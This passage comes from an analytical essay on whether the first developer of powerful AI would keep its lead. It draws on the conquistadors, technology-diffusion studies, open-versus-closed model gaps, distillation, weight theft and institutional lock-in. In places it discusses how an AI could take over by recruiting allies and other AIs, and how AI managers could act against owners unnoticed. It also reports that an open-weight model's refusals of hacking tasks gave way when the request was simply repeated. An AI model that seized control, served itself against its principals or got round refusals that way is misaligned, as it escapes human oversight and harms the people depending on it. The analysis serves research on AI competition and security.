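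The main dispute about the essay was what caused the Spanish victories. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, argued that European diseases had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, setting off a civil war, and by some estimates 60–90% of the population died. In Africa, where people were already immune to Old World diseases, Europeans with similar advantages conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Barnett thought the lesson for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics.

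Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, a small force would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000. Another commenter said that Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed because Kokotajlo assumed a society loses strength in proportion to the people it loses, while Barnett thought a society that loses 90% of its people hardly functions as a state.

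Kokotajlo later suggested that about half the population, not 90%, had died by the time of the conquests. He proposed comparing them with the Black Death, which also killed a large share of the population in Europe. He predicted, without having checked, that it had not let small bands of outsiders take over European kingdoms. The comparison was a good way to choose a case because it starts with the supposed cause, a terrible epidemic, and then looks at what followed, instead of selecting only successful conquests.

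He then tried to guard against hindsight by publishing his forecasts, in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, before reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests. He was 80% confident that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease. After reading the history, he judged that he had been right, because Cortés had ruled Mexico through the captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived. He had also put a 60% chance on finding evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later, but he probably found none.

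Writing the predictions down first made it harder for him to reinterpret what he read, but he was still judging his own forecasts and relying on a history that a commenter criticised as outdated. The underlying sources are also biased. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards' extensive letters and memoirs present their conquests as a just war. Men who wanted rewards from their king also had reason to emphasise their own cunning and say less about luck or allies.

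Local allies were a large part of why Cortés defeated the Aztecs. Kokotajlo's essay puts the army that made the final assault on the Aztec capital at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so the Spaniards were about 1% of their own side. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, so by then the two sides were roughly even in numbers. Cortés began with a tiny share of the region's resources, but he won after persuading many of the Aztecs' enemies and subjects to join him.

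Kokotajlo accepts this. In his talk he described a takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory attracts allies for the next fight. That makes the conquests more relevant to AI in one way, since an AI might also recruit people, or other AIs, who resent whoever is in charge. The Aztecs' resources were less secure than they looked, because many of the people who supplied those resources wanted the empire to fall. An incumbent with 99% of the compute should likewise worry about how much of it is in the hands of people or AI systems that might change sides.

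Commenters also disputed how large the Spaniards' technological advantage was. Kokotajlo called it modest, noting that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. One commenter quoted a military historian who thought Native American armies were thousands of years behind Old World armies in military technology, and that any Old World army able to cross the ocean would probably have won. If that is right, the conquests show what a very large lead can do and give less support to the claim that a slightly superior AI could take over.

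The record should also include other places where Europeans arrived. A commenter on the predictions noted that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China. Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, which the commenter attributed to the Maya being more divided. The Maya had no single emperor whose capture would deliver the whole region. An incumbent with one central AI might likewise be easier to capture than many separate groups with the same total resources.

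### Drawing a fairer sample

These biases push in different directions but do not cancel out, because they differ in size and each affects a different question. A researcher has to correct each one by finding the missing cases.

| Cases people study | Cases they leave out | How lasting leads seem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders that still lead | Leaders that fell | Too lasting | List all the leaders at a past date and follow each one |
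| Followers that caught up | Followers that never did | Too brief | Choose followers by where they stood at the start |
| Wars | Disputes in which the weaker side gave way | Too brief | Count disputes, however they ended |
| Modern Europe | Regions that one power came to dominate | Too brief | Include other regions and periods |
| Famous small conquerors | Expeditions that failed | Too brief | List every expedition below a certain size |
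| Risk-takers who succeeded | Risk-takers who failed | Depends on who took the risks | Find everyone who took the risk, then check the results |

Most of these remedies amount to choosing cases by what people could have known at the start. To study the conquistadors, a historian could list every European expedition of fewer than 2,000 men that tried to conquer an organised state overseas between 1450 and 1600. She would decide in advance what counts as success and how long it must last, and would search shipping records and local chronicles for expeditions that never became famous. Ideally, someone who didn't know how each expedition ended would judge how strong the two sides had been.

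Related cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before his own expedition and modelled his strategy on the conquest of Mexico. As Kokotajlo says, this helps to explain the cluster of victories without appealing to luck, but it also means that the two victories are not fully independent evidence. Later AI systems could learn from earlier ones' attempts in the same way, so one success might make the next more likely.

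Even a fair sample might be too small to rely on. Suppose the historian finds ten independent expeditions, all of which failed. If the true chance of success were 1 in 4, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time. An incumbent that must never lose would need a much longer record of failed challenges before relying on it.

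## Whether AI capabilities spread faster than earlier technologies did

Economists have measured how long followers took to learn about, copy or adopt new technologies. Their results are a fairer baseline for AI than a few famous contests, because the economists usually measured many innovations in the same way.

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets reached rivals. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product worked leaked within about a year.

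Building on that knowledge takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to scientific papers to trace ideas through the American economy. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and, by the same method, 4.8 years for technology. These delays are longer than Mansfield's, probably because a firm has to do its own research and write it up before it can cite anyone.

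Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the first sale of a product and the arrival of competitors for 46 major new products. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. This interval depends on competitors' willingness to enter the market as well as their ability, because firms have little reason to copy a product that few people want yet.

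The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test in July 1945, even though its spies had obtained the design. It still had to find uranium and build reactors, just as an AI developer that learns a rival's methods still needs chips and electricity.

Whole countries took much longer to adopt technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. They estimated the adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. In their model, use climbs steeply just after adoption, when a country has few versions of the technology and each new one adds a lot, and the curve flattens later.

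In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the average adoption lag at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for about half of the variation. Newer technologies spread faster throughout the two centuries studied, so the trend began long before computers.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the method to 31 technologies, including digital ones, and finds that the delay before a technology reaches a country fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. But once the technologies arrive, developing economies still use them only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

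### How far behind the followers are in AI

The AI gap researchers measure most often is between closed and open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and whoever has them can run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. This gap matters to an aligned incumbent because a challenger could start from an open-weight model without training anything.

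Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were an average of about four months behind the best models of any kind. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average delay was six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

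The measured lag between models can depend heavily on the counting rule. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released the previous August, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released in November. So it was eight months behind if we count from the last leader it beat, or five if we count from the first one it didn't. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

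*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found a similar delay in hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its tests of models from most of 2025 had found delays of 6 to 10 months.

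Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a delay of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the delay in hacking skills at six to seven months.

Most of these AI delays are between four and eight months. The 3.4 years in Agarwal and Gort's later period and the four years of the Soviet bomb project are about 5 to 12 times as long. The 45-year average for countries isn't a fair comparison because it measures how long a society takes to adopt a technology, while the AI figures measure how long one developer takes to match another. AI capabilities still spread unusually quickly by the fairer comparisons, but they continue a trend toward faster spread that is at least a century old.

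Closed models overtake each other even faster. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on 18 November 2025 and held it for 23 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then led for 56 days, GPT-5.3 Codex for 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14 and GPT-5.4 Pro for 49, so the five leads lasted about a month on average. The exact order is doubtful, because the margins were only one or two points and the range of error on each score is about ten points wide.

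A company can lead for longer than any of its models, though. OpenAI's models led for 119 of those 156 days. The company's total is the better measure of whether the first group to build a powerful AI would keep its position, because a group can replace its own best model without losing its lead.

### What the published gaps leave out

Published scores probably make followers look closer than they are. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch AI suggests that their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured delay of four months is really almost eight. A smaller error can make followers look further behind, because people who run private tests on Chinese open-weight models may use outside hosting companies,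 which sometimes run degraded versions.

A more serious problem is that developers don't release everything they build. The public delay is the time between the leader's release and the follower's, but the real delay is the time between the leader getting a capability and the follower getting it. Suppose that the public delay is four months, and that the leader holds each model for six months before releasing it while the follower holds its own for one. The real delay is then 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 months.

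Published gaps compare only released models, so a growing lead can look like a shrinking one. If the leader stops releasing its best models, followers soon match the last one it released, and the public gap falls to zero while the leader keeps improving in private. Epoch AI reports that leading companies hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include an AI mathematician that Google DeepMind had announced but not released, with no score. Published gaps are therefore most misleading when a leader keeps its best models private, which is the situation that worries people most.

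Secrecy affects the historical data less than the AI data. Agarwal and Gort could date a product's first sale, and a firm earns nothing from a product it never sells. An AI developer, however, can profit from an unreleased model by using it to do research.

### Why followers can be close in time and far behind in level

In a model that the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published in 1966, a follower can be only months behind the leader and still be much weaker. The leader's level of technology grows at a rate *g* each year. The follower closes a fraction *c* of the gap each year without inventing anything itself.

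A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, so it grows quickly at first and slows as it gets closer to the leader. Eventually it grows at the leader's rate, and the ratio between them stops changing. If the leader's level is *A* and the follower's is *B*, the follower grows at the rate *c*(*A* − *B*)/*B*, where *c* measures how quickly it copies. Setting this equal to the leader's growth rate, *g*, gives *B*/*A* = *c*/(*c* + *g*).

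The same result gives the delay, *T*. The leader was at the follower's present level *T* years ago and has since grown by a factor of e^(*gT*). That factor must equal *A*/*B*, which is 1 + *g*/*c*, so *T* = ln(1 + *g*/*c*)/*g*.

Suppose the follower closes the gap at a rate of 0.5 a year. If the leader grows at 0.05 a year, or about 5%, the follower settles at 91% of the leader's level and is 1.9 years behind. If the leader's growth rate rises to 1, so that its level multiplies by about 2.7 each year, the follower settles at 33% of the leader's level but is only 1.1 years behind.

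| Leader's growth rate (*g*) | Follower's catch-up rate (*c*) | Follower's level | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 91% | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 1.1 years |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 5 months |
| 1 | 10 | 91% | 5 weeks |

In the second row, faster progress nearly halves the delay, but the leader goes from being 1.1 times as capable as the follower to three times as capable. Short delays therefore may not keep rivals evenly matched. The follower would fall from 91% of the leader's capability to 33%, with half of that drop happening within about five and a half months of the rise in the growth rate.

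The last row shows what would prevent this. If the leader grows 20 times as fast, the follower has to catch up 20 times as fast to stay at 91%. People who expect leads to fade and people who expect them to grow can therefore agree about the present delay. They disagree about whether *c* rises with *g*.

The model leaves out followers' own inventions, so it can't describe a follower overtaking the leader. It also treats capability as a single number that we can compare by ratios, but on Epoch AI's index, a score of 160 doesn't mean that an AI model is twice as capable as one with a score of 80. So the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

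### Whether catching up speeds up too

The observed delays imply a rough value for *c* in AI. If followers are four to seven months behind and the leader's capability doubles every four to twelve months, *c* is between about 0.9 and 2.7.

This is far above the historical figure for countries. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converged at about 4% a year, or a *c* of roughly 0.04. At that rate, a gap takes about 17 years to halve. Selection explains part of the difference, because their figure covers all kinds of countries, while the AI figures cover only whichever follower is doing best.

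Even with a high *c*, followers may not stay level with the leader. If a product improves by 5% a year, a competitor 3.4 years behind is at about 85% of the leader's level. If AI capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind is at 50%. So although AI spreads in fewer months than earlier products did, AI followers may be further behind in capability than followers of those products were.

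The catch-up rate *c* has risen a great deal, but the historical evidence doesn't show that faster progress (a higher *g*) made it rise. Delays became much shorter during the twentieth century, and Comin and colleagues found that countries converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on older ones. But American growth per person stayed at around 2% a year throughout, so *c* rose for other reasons, probably including better communications and more educated workers. In Nelson and Phelps's model, *c* depends on the follower's education.

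Countries that are behind can deliberately speed up their adoption of new technologies. Comin and Hobijn found that the rapid development of Japan, and later of the East Asian "Tigers", coincided with much shorter delays in adopting technologies. A government that wanted to catch up in AI could likewise spend heavily on chips and on training researchers.

There are good reasons to expect followers in AI to catch up faster as progress speeds up. AI systems that speed up the leader's research become available a few months later to followers, who can use them in their own research. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs or steal its weights, which could be much faster than working out its methods.

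However, some parts of catching up depend on people and construction. A follower has to hire researchers, buy chips and get electricity to a new data centre, and these won't speed up tenfold just because the leader's research does. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to lag behind research for a similar reason, though he later withdrew the larger argument about hoarded ideas.

The record so far is mixed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML test, reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The first really capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although it didn't fully catch up. In the Nelson–Phelps model, a delay of more than a year requires *c* to be below 1, and a delay of four months requires it to be at least 2, unless capability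 doubles more often than every four months. If these delays are comparable, *c* has at least doubled.

Estimates of the delay may not be comparable. Epoch AI estimated an average delay of only three months from January 2023 to October 2025, a period that includes the long wait for a model to match GPT-4. For early 2026 it estimated four months, and the gap in its index had grown from 7 points to 8. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on outside data, found that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

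In the Nelson–Phelps model, the delay should shorten when progress speeds up, even if the catch-up rate *c* stays the same. If delays hold steady while progress accelerates, *c* must be falling. A steady delay of a few months is therefore weaker evidence that leads fade than it first appears.

Hacking skills were a useful test of how fast AI capabilities spread in 2026, because the leading models suddenly improved. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match them. The first results suggest that open-weight models will take a while to catch up. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American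 models.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, the model did better than GLM-5.2 but couldn't complete the hardest stages of turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. By October, Epoch AI's estimate of the delay was still only six to seven months. These findings are consistent if the followers were far behind in skill but not very far behind in time, as in the second row of the table.

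yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found the same combination using a different index of general ability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### Reaching a dangerous level from behind

A follower's position relative to the leader matters most if the two compete directly. But some dangers depend on whether anyone reaches a fixed level of ability. If an AI needs an ability level of 100 to help someone design a dangerous disease, a follower that reaches 100 is a threat even if the leader is by then at 300. Capabilities can therefore spread in relative terms, as followers narrow the ratio between the leader's ability and their own, or in absolute terms, as more people gain access to a given ability.

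Faster progress can slow relative spread and speed up absolute spread at the same time. In the second row of the table, the follower has fallen to a third of the leader's level, but it reaches each level 1.1 years after the leader did, instead of 1.9. A leader in this position is stronger than its rivals but has less warning of what they will soon be able to do.

How far AI capabilities spread in absolute terms also depends on cost, and latecomers pay less. AISI compared the prices of running closed and open-weight models with similar skills on hacking tasks that both could always complete. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These are advertised prices, which may not match what the developers or other companies spend on computing.

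Training a model to a level that someone has already reached also takes less computing over time, which researchers call catch-up algorithmic progress. In frontier progress, by contrast, a developer uses better methods to reach a level that nobody has reached before.

Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train some models give a rough idea of how fast the computation needed to match a given model falls. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in early 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher with 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as many, which is roughly a 2.8-fold fall per year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in February 2025. Five months later, an open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series scored slightly higher with 4.8 × 10^24, about a seventh as many. If that pace had continued for a year, the fall would have been more than 100-fold.

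If training a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million today, the cost would fall to $1 million in about four and a half years at the slower estimated rate, and in less than a year at the faster one. Governments might have time to set up an inspection system in the first case, but hardly in the second.

Neither rate is reliable. The error ranges for the Claude and Qwen3 scores overlap, and Epoch AI has to estimate the training computation for closed models because developers don't publish it. A follower may also have learned from a stronger model's outputs, relying on computation already done by others, and the totals may leave out failed experiments. The faster rate comes from a single gap of five months, so extending it to a year magnifies small errors. It seems safe to say only that the required computation falls severalfold each year.

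When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. AISI points out that a release can't be undone, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times got around this.

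An incumbent can't stop this kind of spread by staying ahead, but it might use its lead to make the spread less harmful. AISI describes the delay as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. If they find and fix the weaknesses that today's best models can exploit, an open-weight model that reaches the same skill six months later will have fewer targets. For hacking, the level of skill that makes a model dangerous therefore rises as defences improve, so how far a follower is behind the leader does matter. That level rises much more slowly for engineered diseases, because people can't update their bodies the way they update software.

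Even software fixes take time to reach users, and in the meantime they can show attackers where the flaws are. Developers of the Firefox web browser, for example, publish security fixes before users receive them in an update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skill, but it only had to exploit flaws that somebody else had already found.

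## What changes when skills and organisations can be copied exactly

A follower in AI can hire researchers and build data centres, much as industrial followers hired engineers and built factories. It may also be able to copy the leader's trained model, which is a file. Nobody could copy a skilled worker this way. Skills were hard to pass on, which protected many past leaders from their rivals but also contributed to the decline of some.

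### Why human skills copy badly

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected data from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries on the cost and time needed to copy 48 new products legally. On average, copying cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long. At that rate, if an innovator spent four years on a product and a rival began copying it the day it went on sale, the rival's version would be ready about 2.8 years later.

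Individual products varied widely around these averages. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that copying about half of the products cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, copying saved no money, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products. Patents mattered less. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised copying costs by 11%, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Fourteen of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so the innovators estimated those figures and may have overrated how hard their work was to copy.

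Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and organisations have but can't fully write down. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that it has become a much bigger obstacle to copying weapons. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China had far more foreign trade and investment than Germany ever had, and could steal designs by hacking, yet it struggled to match American stealth fighters. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make a material. An impurity in a turbine blade can cause a disaster.

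Even the original owner can lose tacit knowledge. The Gillis give an example in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019). When the US Navy began refurbishing its Trident warheads in the 1990s, it couldn't make Fogbank, a material that American engineers had created in the 1980s. The people who knew how had retired or moved on without leaving written instructions. The Navy spent $69 million and more than ten years learning to make it again.

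The Gillis also think that stolen information helps most when a country has only one or two problems left to solve. The final stage of a project can be very expensive. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. In AI, a stolen training method would likewise help the developers closest behind the leader most.

The argument fits the most complex weapons best. In the same 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that earlier expectations of widespread drone warfare now looked "surreal", but cheap drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) objects that the Gillis don't discuss the arms trade at length, although a country can often buy a weapon it can't build. Similarly, many companies already pay for access to a leading AI model.

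Armed forces have to reorganise to make good use of a new weapon. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but its navy treated carriers mainly as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies overtook the British by learning to use carriers as their main striking force. When a method is cheap but requires a lot of reorganisation, newcomers have the advantage. Horowitz found that older militant groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, were slower to take up suicide bombing than younger groups.

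### What copying gives the leader

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay from January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do almost anything a person can. Jeff Dean, a celebrated Google engineer, can work on only a few problems at a time. If an AI had his skills, Google could run a million copies of it, each with his judgement and tacit knowledge.

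Copying also makes expensive training worthwhile. Suppose it costs $1 billion to give an AI deep expertise in law, chip design and every system a company uses. That is $1 billion per worker if the company runs one copy, but $1,000 per worker if it runs a million. Human employees each have to be trained separately, and no company could afford to send all of them to university for thirty years.

Patel thinks the same would apply to teams and managers. A company could copy a small group that works well together and give each copy a different project. Copies of its chief executive could replace all its middle managers, so everyone would pursue the same plan. The Fogbank problem would disappear too, because a stored model doesn't retire or forget. An incumbent could keep every model it had trained and restart one if it needed an old skill.

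In the past, a rich leader could offer higher salaries, but there were only so many outstanding engineers to hire. If money buys compute and compute runs more copies of the best AI, an early advantage in wealth becomes an advantage in talent as well.

### What copying gives the follower

A thief who steals a model gets much more than a thief who steals a blueprint. Engineers have to supply the know-how that a blueprint leaves out, but a model's weights already contain the skills that training produced, including any that nobody could explain. The Gillis cite reports that China took over 50 terabytes of data on American fighters, radars, missiles and engines in about 15 years, and they argue that the data helped China less than people feared. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, and a thief who copied it would have a working system, provided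 the thief's engineers had suitable chips and software to run it.

But theft gives the follower the leader's current capability, not necessarily its rate of progress. Suppose a follower uses theft to catch up with a leader that doubles its capability every six months, while the follower takes twelve months to double its own. After a year, the leader's capability has quadrupled and the follower's has only doubled, so the follower is half as capable as the leader, six months behind, and would have to keep stealing to stay level.

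A stolen AI may be more useful than a stolen missile, because a model that can do AI research could help the thief build the next model. The thief would gain much of the leader's know-how, but not its unpublished data or compute.

A follower can use distillation to copy part of a stronger model's ability without stealing anything from the leader's computers. It sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The follower acquires mainly the skills that the answers demonstrate, and it needs a reasonably good model to start with. The leader can make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning and closing accounts that seem to be used to collect training data. It can also distil its own models, for instance by using its largest one to train smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

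Early in 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used its models' outputs for training. By 2026 Anthropic was also accusing Chinese developers of distilling its models on a large scale. These accusations come from competitors, and outsiders can't easily check them. Even if they are true, they don't show how much of the followers' progress came from distillation rather than their own research.

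The leader could prevent distillation by refusing to sell access, but it would lose the revenue. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI might outgrow everyone else, but probably only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block profitable sales that its own companies were competing to make. Announcements can also help rivals. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model did more computing on each question, and Davidson thinks this made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

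He also points out that a leader in AI needs things it can't copy, such as factories, raw materials and people to do manual work. Most of these are in other countries. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but the factory and the robots would be in Germany. The leader could avoid this by building everything at home, but its economy would grow more slowly while it did so.

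So far, copying hasn't let any developer pull far ahead of its competitors. Later in 2025, Patel wrote that something had kept cancelling out any single laboratory's runaway advantage, perhaps staff poaching, rumours or reverse engineering. A reader suggested another reason, that much of the progress had come from data available to every developer. If that is right, leads could grow once progress comes mainly from private data generated by each developer's own systems.

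### Compute, which nobody can copy

Copying a model's file costs almost nothing, but running it requires chips, electricity and time. Suppose an incumbent has 990,000 chips, a thief has 10,000, and each copy of the model needs one chip. After the theft, their models are equally good, but the incumbent can still run 99 times as many copies.

The incumbent can also use its chips to let each copy think for longer. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on running its AI chief executive, which could compare thousands of strategies before choosing one. A thief with the same weights couldn't afford that much thinking, so its decisions would often be worse.

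The incumbent has 99 times as many copies as the thief but does research less than 99 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and many copies will have the same idea. If, for illustration, research speed rises with the square root of the number of copies, the incumbent is about ten times as fast. That would still be a large advantage, but smaller than its advantage in compute.

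Compute protects the incumbent less when the thief can choose where to attack. Suppose the incumbent spreads its 99 units of compute evenly over 200 sites it must defend, and the thief uses its single unit to attack one of them. The thief then has about twice as much compute at that site as the incumbent. Copying helps the incumbent recover, since it can start more copies there once it notices the attack, and can send a software fix found at one site to the other 199. But that doesn't help if the first attack does irreparable damage, or if the thief needs only one copy to design a dangerous disease.

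### Whether leaders would still decline

Incumbents have often lost their position because of internal problems, and AI might remove some of the causes. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGIs could pursue the same goals for millions or perhaps trillions of years. They claim only that this is technically possible. Human institutions change their goals partly because founders die and successors interpret their wishes differently. An AI institution could store an exact copy of an AI that understood the original goals, consult it in disputes and replace any newer AI that had drifted from those goals. It could keep copies in many places in case of disaster, and a loyal AI workforce would have no reason to rebel.

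Digital records can last this long because copies can correct each other. Suppose the institution keeps three copies of a record, and each has an independent 1% chance of developing an error at a particular place before the next check. If the institution goes with the majority, the record is wrong at that place only when at least two copies fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, it happens about 0.001% of the time. The institution can repair damaged copies after each check, so errors don't build up.

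Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Their argument therefore explains how an actor that already dominates the world might stay in charge, but it applies much less to a leader that still has serious rivals.

Succession might still be a problem, because the people an AI obeys will die even if the AI does not. China's Qin dynasty, which fell soon after defeating its last rival, had this problem. According to the traditional account, when its First Emperor died, two of his officials forged an order that removed his chosen heir. An AI that obeys whoever holds an office could carry out a forged order as faithfully as a real one. The founders could avoid this by giving the AI fixed goals instead of a master, but then they could not correct any mistake in the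 goals.

A company that can copy its workers should lose less when one leaves. In 1957 eight researchers left William Shockley's transistor company to start Fairchild Semiconductor, and Shockley's company never recovered. Patel lists this group, the "Traitorous Eight", among the teams an AI company might like to copy. If a copy went elsewhere, the AI company would still have the original. But one leak could give a rival all of the company's skills, whereas a departing engineer takes only what one person knows. Patel expects AI companies to rely on secret models and data once any company can copy skilled workers. General Motors could hire as many Tesla engineers as it liked, but it wouldn't get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving data used to train it.

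Inertia should weaken too. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that even the best companies can't clone themselves and take over every market. They consist of people, who aren't interchangeable, so they can't reliably reproduce their culture. A company made up of AIs could copy its best department and close the others. If Britain's navy had consisted of AIs, it could have retrained all its officers to fight with carriers as soon as it saw the need, but it would still have had to recognise that need first. An institution designed to preserve its original goals would also have to decide whether a habit such as reliance on battleships was one of those goals or only a means to them.

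Complacency is harder to remove because it is sometimes rational. Suppose an incumbent earns 80 a year from an old product, and a new product that replaces it would earn 100. The incumbent gains only 20 by introducing the new product, while a newcomer gains 100. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it applies whether people or AIs make the decision. But if the incumbent expects a newcomer to introduce the product anyway, it stands to lose its 80 and has good reason to move first. An AI might recognise this threat better than a human manager would, and so avoid complacency that comes from wishful thinking.

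A dominant company may also lose touch with what people want. Patel, again following Branwen, thinks internal planning can be very efficient for a while but needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. A company that took over most of the economy would lose much of that measure. Patel also expects shareholders to have more trouble controlling the company, because they would know almost nothing compared with its AI managers. He said he was only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such companies would work. Still, his worry about shareholders applies directly to an incumbent whose AI is supposed to follow human wishes. Managers have often run companies for their own benefit, and an AI could do so without the owners understanding what had happened.

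### Mistakes that every copy makes

Different people tend to make different mistakes, so they can catch each other's. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time, three independent reviewers will all miss it 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one AI with the same information may all miss it on the same occasions, so it could still get through nearly 10% of the time. The real figure would probably be in between, because copies can give different answers when they start from different instructions or make different random choices.

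So a majority vote can protect a stored record without protecting the decisions based on it. The five copies can agree on exactly what the founders wrote and all misunderstand it in the same way. Exact copying would then preserve the misunderstanding for as long as the institution lasted.

A trick that persuades one copy of an AI to ignore its instructions might work on a million copies. Banana growers had a similar problem when they relied on the Gros Michel variety. They grew it from cuttings, so the plants were genetically almost identical, and a fungus that could kill one could kill nearly all of them. By the 1960s the fungus had forced exporters to switch to another variety.

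Theft makes this weakness worse, because a challenger that has stolen the incumbent's model can test thousands of attacks on it in private, then use only the successful ones against the real system. No general in history could rehearse a battle against an exact copy of the enemy commander. The incumbent can search its own copies for the same weaknesses and would have far more compute, but it has to find and fix them before the challenger finds one it can exploit.

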